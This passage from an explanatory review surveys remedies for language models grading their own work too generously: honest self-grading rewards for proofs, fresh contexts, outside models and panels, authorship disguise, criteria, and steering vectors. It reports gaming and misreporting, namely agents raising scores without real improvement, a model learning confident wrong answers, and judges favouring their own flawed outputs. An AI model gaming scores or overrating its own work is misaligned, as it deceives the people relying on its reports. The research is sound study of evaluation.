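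False improvement can occur even when no model does the grading. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly optimised code against a measured score. On one benchmark, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the score without improving performance on the real task.

### Rewarding honest grades

If a model grades its own work too generously, developers can try to train it to grade honestly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) did this for mathematical proofs. Before this training, a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply tended to call it correct, even when a separately trained checker easily found flaws.

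The researchers trained the checker first. Mathematicians graded a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the checker earned more reward the closer its grade came to theirs. But it could still earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right grade and inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained a second checker to assess whether the reported faults were real. Adding this assessment to the reward raised the average quality score of the first checker's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its grades less accurate.

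The proof writer then had to grade its own work, and its reward depended on both tasks:

reward = 0.76 × proof's grade + 0.24 × accuracy of self-grade × quality of self-assessment

Accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the self-grade and the checker's grade. A writer earns 0 for calling a worthless proof perfect and 0.24 for admitting that it is worthless and explaining why. For a proof with minor errors, an honest, well-explained grade of 0.5 earns 0.62, while a claim of perfection earns at most 0.50. A perfect proof with an honest grade earns 1, so the best policy is to find and fix the faults before finishing.

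The trained model wrote a first draft of each proof and revised it up to seven times, stopping when it gave itself full marks. On 31 difficult olympiad problems, the average quality of its final proofs rose substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts. The proof it graded highest out of 32 scored well above the average. The developers' own checker supplied these scores, and the model had started as a version of that checker, so the two could miss the same errors. But human experts also graded the model's strongest competition proofs, which came from a search that used much more computation, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam.

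The effect of training depends heavily on what the reward measures. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports on a method that rewards a model for being certain of its answers. The reward rose steadily, but after 150 training steps accuracy collapsed as the model learned to give wrong answers with confidence.

Shao and colleagues' success doesn't show why the untrained writer rated its own flawed proofs so highly. The checker that found the flaws hadn't written the proof, but it had also been trained to grade. They note that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accept invalid proofs in general. If the untrained writer would have rated another model's flawed proofs just as highly, the training corrected poor grading rather than a bias toward its own work.

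## Remedies from human research, tested on models

Only people who can train a model can reward it for honest grades, as DeepSeek's researchers did with proofs. Everyone else has to work with the judge they have. Managers and psychologists have long had the same problem with people. Their remedies mostly change the situation instead of the person, by bringing in another judge, hiding who did the work, or making the judge justify how they reached a verdict. Each remedy has a rough counterpart for a language model.

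### Another judge

In Staw's experiment, business students put less money into a failing division when someone else had chosen it. Staw and Jerry Ross later advised companies to replace the person who started a failing project or have someone else make the later decisions.

Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tested this on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. Each read about a $100,000 sales effort that had already used $60,000, and whose customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Half read that they had approved the budget themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had approved it. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the whole $100,000. Spending the $40,000 would return only $20,000 on average, so on the money alone they should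 have stopped.

The results supported changing the decision-maker only under some conditions. Staw and Ross had also suggested reassuring managers that a failed decision had been reasonable at the time, so that they would feel less pressure to rescue it. The results did not support that advice.

Banks provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior executives predicted both the money set aside for loan losses and write-offs of bad loans. Bad loans did not predict turnover, so the banks weren't simply dismissing the executives responsible. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* is a cleaner test because the chief executives of the Indian banks it covered retired at a fixed age, however well the bank was doing. Their successors also set aside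 more for bad loans and lent less.

However, a new chief executive has a selfish reason to declare losses early, while the predecessor can still take the blame. The banks' new judges may have been less biased than the old ones, or biased in the opposite direction.

For a model, the easiest new judge to get is the same model in a fresh context. In Khullar and colleagues' code tests, this restored almost perfect separation of working patches from broken ones. The main drawback is extra computation. Khullar and colleagues point out that a new conversation can't reuse the model's earlier calculations on the text, while a follow-up question in the same conversation can.

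The benefit of a fresh session was much less clear in Song's study of planted errors, where a fresh review scored only slightly higher than one in the original conversation. But a second review in that conversation, with the first still visible, did clearly worse, with an F1 score of 21.7% compared with 28.6% for the fresh review. Only 21.0% of the errors reported in the second review were real, compared with 26.2% for a single review in the same conversation, apparently because looking again produced more reports without finding more real errors.

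A fresh reviewer that also received the original request scored 23.8%. The difference between this score and that of a reviewer that saw only the work fell just short of statistical significance, but it gives little reason to add background to the reviewer's prompt. Still, a reviewer needs the request to notice that the work answers the wrong question.

### Another model

A fresh context removes the conversation but leaves the model's taste and its gaps in knowledge. A model from another developer might not share them.

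In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 pieces of work, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, to three outside models. Given only the work, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0% and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0%. None of these scores differed significantly from the 28.6% that Claude scored in a fresh session.

The outside model was more useful alongside Claude than in place of it. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude caught 64 (42.7%). The mixed pair's advantage may have more to do with GPT-5.4's ability than with its being a different model, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well. On the 29 pieces of work for which all the reviews succeeded, the two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76 errors and the mixed pair caught 82, a difference that could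 be chance. The 56.7% is also the highest result for a mixed pair, and the rate was as low as 44.7% when the same reviews were paired differently.

Even in the best pair, the two models missed many of the same errors. Claude's review caught 37.3% of the errors and GPT-5.4's caught 42.7%. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have caught about 64% (0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427).

If anything, Claude reviewed its own code better than GPT-5.4 did, scoring 40.7% to 29.8% with the same prompt. On technical tutorials, every outside reviewer beat Claude. The errors were inserted deliberately, so these scores don't measure how well Claude finds mistakes that come from its own misunderstandings. Outside models also raise false alarms. By Song's rough keyword count, 9.4% of these came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of those were claims that a real tool or feature did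 not exist.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checking with outside checking on a much larger scale, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems with known answers. They imagined a system in which one model keeps answering until a checker accepts an answer, and estimated how much the checker would raise accuracy:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

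Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 69% of accepted answers are right, 9 points more than without the checker. If the checker accepted only 30% of the wrong answers, the gain would be 22 points. A checker that accepts many wrong answers can therefore lose most of its value even if it accepts every right one.

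Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Training for reasoning widened the gap, making models better at checking other families' answers and worse at checking their own.

Some of this gap would appear even if the checkers were perfectly fair. Lu and colleagues measured self-checking on the judge's own answers, but averaged outside checking over answers from many other models, some of them much weaker. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60. The strongest models had also often checked their work before submitting it, which left fewer errors for a further check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of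 DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Using several outside models can help more. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Then Qwen and three models from other developers each solved the problem once, without reading any other solutions, and Liu selected the answer that most of them reached. The table shows how often each selection method produced a right answer.

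| How the answer was chosen | AIME 2024 (maths) | Olympiad problems | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen scored its own 12 solutions | 30.0% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
| Most common answer among the 12 | 36.7% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| Panel's majority answer | 56.7% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice from the 12 | 56.7% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

Choosing Qwen's most common answer worked better than relying on its scores for its own work. When Liu measured the panel's majority answer directly, it was right on 70% of the AIME problems, while Qwen had produced a right solution for only 56.7%. The other models therefore evidently added mathematical ability as well as a different viewpoint. Liu also ran experiments with panels matched for accuracy, and concluded that the main benefit comes from models making different mistakes. AIME has only 30 problems, so the panel's 20-point lead over counting Qwen's answers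 is a difference of six problems.

A panel fails when its members make the same mistake. Suppose all four models are wrong on the same 20% of questions, and each independently has a 70% chance of giving the most popular wrong answer. All four will then agree on that answer in 0.20 × 0.70⁴ = 0.048, or about 5% of questions, and their votes will look the same as when they are all correct. Liu found no unanimous wrong answers on AIME, but found them on 3% of the science questions and 14% of the questions in a broad multiple-choice test. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it can't choose between two essays or research plans.

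In an Anthropic engineering post, Rajasekaran describes using a separate agent to judge whole applications. Rajasekaran had a single agent and a three-agent system, made up of a planner, a builder and an evaluator, each make an editor for retro video games. The single agent's version looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison, and the planner had expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the evaluator.

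The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning before its judgments were reasonable. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. Even so, Anthropic reports that making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making the builder critical of its own work. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the builder could do reliably, but it still helped with the hardest parts.

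### Hidden authorship

Academic journals hide authors' names so that reviewers judge the work alone. *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared reviews of the same computer science conference papers with and without the names. Seeing the names raised the odds of a favourable recommendation for a famous author's paper by a factor of about 1.6. That is a bias towards status, though, and it is much harder to hide from people that a piece of work is their own. Trouche and colleagues did this by swapping answers, but about half of their participants noticed.

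A developer can easily remove an authorship label from a model's prompt, and in Choi and colleagues' debates this made some models much less deferential to their peers. But the judge may still recognize the author from the text, or simply like the text.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise a judge model's own writing. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explained their choices. A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms, and the judge compared its own answer with another model's, where only one was right.

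Replacing some words in the explanations with synonyms made judges somewhat better at rejecting their own wrong answers. Mistral Small's success rate rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. The synonyms don't seem to have made the explanations worse. Thirty people compared 500 originals with their altered versions and found no difference in quality, and the change had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

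The synonyms may not have worked by hiding the author. Kimi K2 recognised its own answers almost as often after the change (65.9%) as before it (67.0%). A judge that favours its own phrasing could also favour an answer less once the phrasing changes, even if it never identified the answer as its own.

There may also have been little self-preference to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the original comparisons with their matched control, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B favoured other models' wrong answers over their own. Llama 4 Scout gave 35.3% of the vote to its own wrong answers, but only 6.5 percentage points remained after the control. A remedy that lowers a model's vote for itself by more than this excess biases the model against its own answers.

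Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected this more thorough disguise to work better, but judges recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more strongly. Once the styles matched, judges apparently chose the answer they believed was correct. Rewording can't fix that, because the judge is wrong about the content.

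Style still affected the stronger judges' choices. Mahbub and Feng paired the rival's right answer with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong answer with the rival's explanation. The three stronger models then chose the right answer more often.

The researchers also tried restyling code without changing what it did. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at rejecting its own faulty programs in favour of GPT-3.5's working ones rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, but Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy against GPT-4o stayed at 37.2%. Some of these comparisons apparently involved fewer than 20 programs. Each rewrite could also introduce an error.

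### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. People usually find the study that agrees with them more convincing. Telling participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible did little to change this. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers instead told them to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

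General appeals to fairness don't seem to help models either. In *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided by majority vote which was better. One prompt warned Llama that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs, but told it to choose its own summary if that was objectively better. The warning corrected none of the cases in which Llama had wrongly preferred its own summary.

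The paper's figures also imply that the warning reversed 88% of Llama's correct votes for GPT-3.5 and all of its correct votes for itself. That would leave Llama wrong almost every time, which is hard to believe. The two figures may instead be the shares of votes that stayed the same, in which case the warning had almost no effect.

A closer counterpart to Lord and colleagues' instruction would be to ask a model whether it would accept the same argument if it led to the other answer, or to have it list the reasons a patch might fail before scoring it. There is little evidence that such prompts work. In the engineer's case, the reviewer that looked for bugs was only a little less confident in the failing patch. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking for reasoning before a verdict does not reliably help either.

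A prompt that demands objections will produce them even when the work is good. To show that the prompt reduces bias, an experimenter would have to test it on good and bad work, some written by the judge and some by others. If it lowers every score by the same amount, it has made the judge harsher without reducing the bias.

### Accountability and written criteria

People judge their own decisions more critically when they expect to explain them, but the kind of explanation matters. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) found that people invested less in a losing product when they expected others to evaluate how they had made the decision rather than how it turned out. Setting a minimum target in advance also reduced investment. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of such research, concluded that accountability works best when people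 learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend their decision, and those who know the audience's view tend to adopt it.

A model has no reputation to protect, so it can be held accountable only through standards in its instructions or training that rewards it for meeting them. Rajasekaran's system came close to setting targets in advance. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agreed on what the finished part had to do. One stage of the game editor had 27 criteria. The evaluator then graded the result on several qualities, and the stage failed if any score fell below its minimum. The builder agreed to the criteria before it had any finished work to defend, and the evaluator could less easily excuse the faults it found.

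Written criteria also change the work being judged. Rajasekaran gave the same design criteria to the builder and the evaluator, and even the first designs, made before any feedback, were better. This makes it harder to tell how much the criteria improved the judging. One line in the criteria, which said that the best designs were "museum quality", also had the unintended effect of pushing the designs towards one particular look.

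Precise criteria do not guarantee fairness. When Pombal and colleagues asked GPT-5 only whether programs would pass specific tests, it was still lenient towards its own.

A developer can also train a model on a norm against leniency. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026, that includes an instruction to evaluate and monitor other models, including Claude's own copies and successors, without special leniency. But Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, still scored story elements higher in Chae and colleagues' experiment when a label described them as its own selection. To test whether the norm has any effect, Anthropic would need to compare two versions of a model, one trained with it and one without.

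### Experience and tests

Trading experience can weaken the endowment effect. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) gave people at a sports memorabilia show one of two items at random and offered to swap it for the other. Dealers swapped nearly half the time, as expected if half of them had randomly received the item they liked less. Ordinary visitors swapped less than a quarter of the time. Dealers may have been less attached to their possessions to begin with, but visitors who traded often behaved more like dealers.

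A model doesn't normally gain experience from one conversation to the next. Feedback can reach it through its context, for example as a test result, or through further training.

Running the work is the most dependable kind of feedback, because the result doesn't depend on who wrote it or on what the judge believes. Rajasekaran's evaluator used a browser tool to click through the application as a user would, and so found features that looked finished but didn't work. This took time, with some design runs lasting up to four hours. Tests also reveal only the faults they reach, so the evaluator missed bugs in parts of the application that it hadn't explored thoroughly. Some qualities, such as whether an essay is dull, can't be tested this way.

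Lu and colleagues' results suggest that checking without running anything works best when checking is easier than solving. For example, it is easier to confirm that a finished sudoku grid follows the rules than to fill one in. Checkers helped more in logic and maths than on questions of fact, where a model that doesn't know the answer usually can't check it either.

Training on outcomes is closer to what List's dealers went through. Barzdukas and colleagues trained Llama on pairs of verdicts, rewarding the one that the three outside models supported. Llama then corrected 49% of the votes in which it had wrongly preferred itself, while changing only about a tenth of its correct votes. But the description suggests that the researchers trained it on the same kinds of examples they tested it on, and perhaps on the same examples, so the results may overstate how well the training works. Tsui's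 correction training and DeepSeek's proof grading are better evidence that training can help.

### Changing the model's activations

One remedy, altering a model's activations, has no human counterpart. Tsui used it to get Llama to correct more errors, and Barzdukas and colleagues used a similar method against self-preference. They computed a steering vector by taking the average difference between Llama's activations when it judged fairly and when it wrongly favoured its own summary. They then added a small multiple of this vector to the activations each time Llama judged a pair of summaries. They also tried a vector that a program adjusted by trial and error until Llama chose the other summary.

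The first three columns of the table show how many votes changed. The last column applies those rates to an invented set of 100 votes: 30 where Llama wrongly chose its own summary, 40 where it rightly chose its own, and 30 where it rightly chose GPT-3.5's. Without a remedy, 70 of these votes are right. "Labels" indicates whether the researchers built the vector from prompts that named the author.

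| Method | Wrong self-votes changed | Right self-votes changed | Right votes for the rival changed | Right votes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, labels | 97% | 93% | 20% | 56 |
| Averaged vector, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% | 57 |
| Adjusted vector, labels | 23% | 78% | 83% | 21 |
| Adjusted vector, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% | 65 |
| Training on verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% | 78 |

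Despite the headline figure of 97%, every vector would lower the judge's accuracy in this example. The averaged vectors reversed nearly all of Llama's votes for itself, deserved or not, and left most of its votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged, which replaces its bias towards itself with a bias against itself. Training corrected half as many wrong votes, but it is the only method here that would make the judge more accurate.

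Even the 97% may not be an improvement. Barzdukas and colleagues had people check 283 of the outside models' verdicts. These people agreed with 80.2% of the verdicts overall, but with only 43.8% of those that had marked Llama's vote as wrongly self-favouring, so on those summaries they sided with Llama more often than not. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

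### When a remedy goes too far

Any remedy that makes a judge doubt its own work will cost it some right answers. As with revised answers, the result depends on the share of verdicts that are right at first, *a*. A remedy that corrects a share *f* of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share *s* of the right ones raises accuracy only when:

*f* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

To improve a judge that is right 90% of the time, a remedy has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one. Barzdukas and colleagues' training changed about 49% of wrong verdicts and about 10% of right ones. At those rates, it would help a judge that is right up to about 83% of the time and harm a more accurate one.

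Replacing words with synonyms, as Mahbub and Feng did, involves the same trade-off. Accuracy on all the questions rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. Llama 3.1 8B gained 5.4 points, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.8. DeepSeek-V3 did overrate its own answers, judging them better in 73% of comparisons when they deserved to win 66%, but the synonyms made more of its verdicts wrong than they corrected.

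A code reviewer that overcorrects raises false alarms. In an earlier experiment that Song describes, a second round of review produced 62% more false alarms without finding more of the planted errors. A builder that trusts its reviewer may then change code that was fine. Hiding a model's first answer carries a similar risk, because Kumaran and colleagues' models accepted bad advice too easily when they couldn't see their first answers.

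Developers can detect overcorrection by testing a reviewer on good work too, including some of its own. If the tests contain only faulty work, a reviewer looks better the more faults it reports. In the table below, evidence counts as strong if the remedy has made models' judgments of their own work more accurate, not just harsher.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence on models |
|---|---|---|
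| Fresh context | Commitment and own-turn presentation | Strong for a model's own patches, but no clear gain over a single review for planted errors |
| Different model | Familiar style and shared errors | Moderate, though hard to separate from the reviewer's ability |
| Panel that solves the problem independently | Shared errors | Strong in maths, weaker in science, not applicable to open-ended work |
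| Removing authorship labels | Belief about authorship | Moderate, with small effects on scores |
| Changing the wording | Familiar style | Weak, with small gains from synonyms and harm from paraphrase |
| Warnings and demands for objections | General optimism and commitment | Weak, and warnings alone seem to fail |
| Written criteria and norms | Leniency towards known faults | Weak, mostly one engineer's experience |
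| Running the work | Evaluator uncertainty and shared errors | Strong wherever a test can reach the fault |
| Training on graded verdicts | Leniency and the habit of not rechecking | Moderate, and strongest for mathematical proofs |
| Steering activations | Preference for its own output, whatever the cause | Weak, from one small model, with serious side effects |
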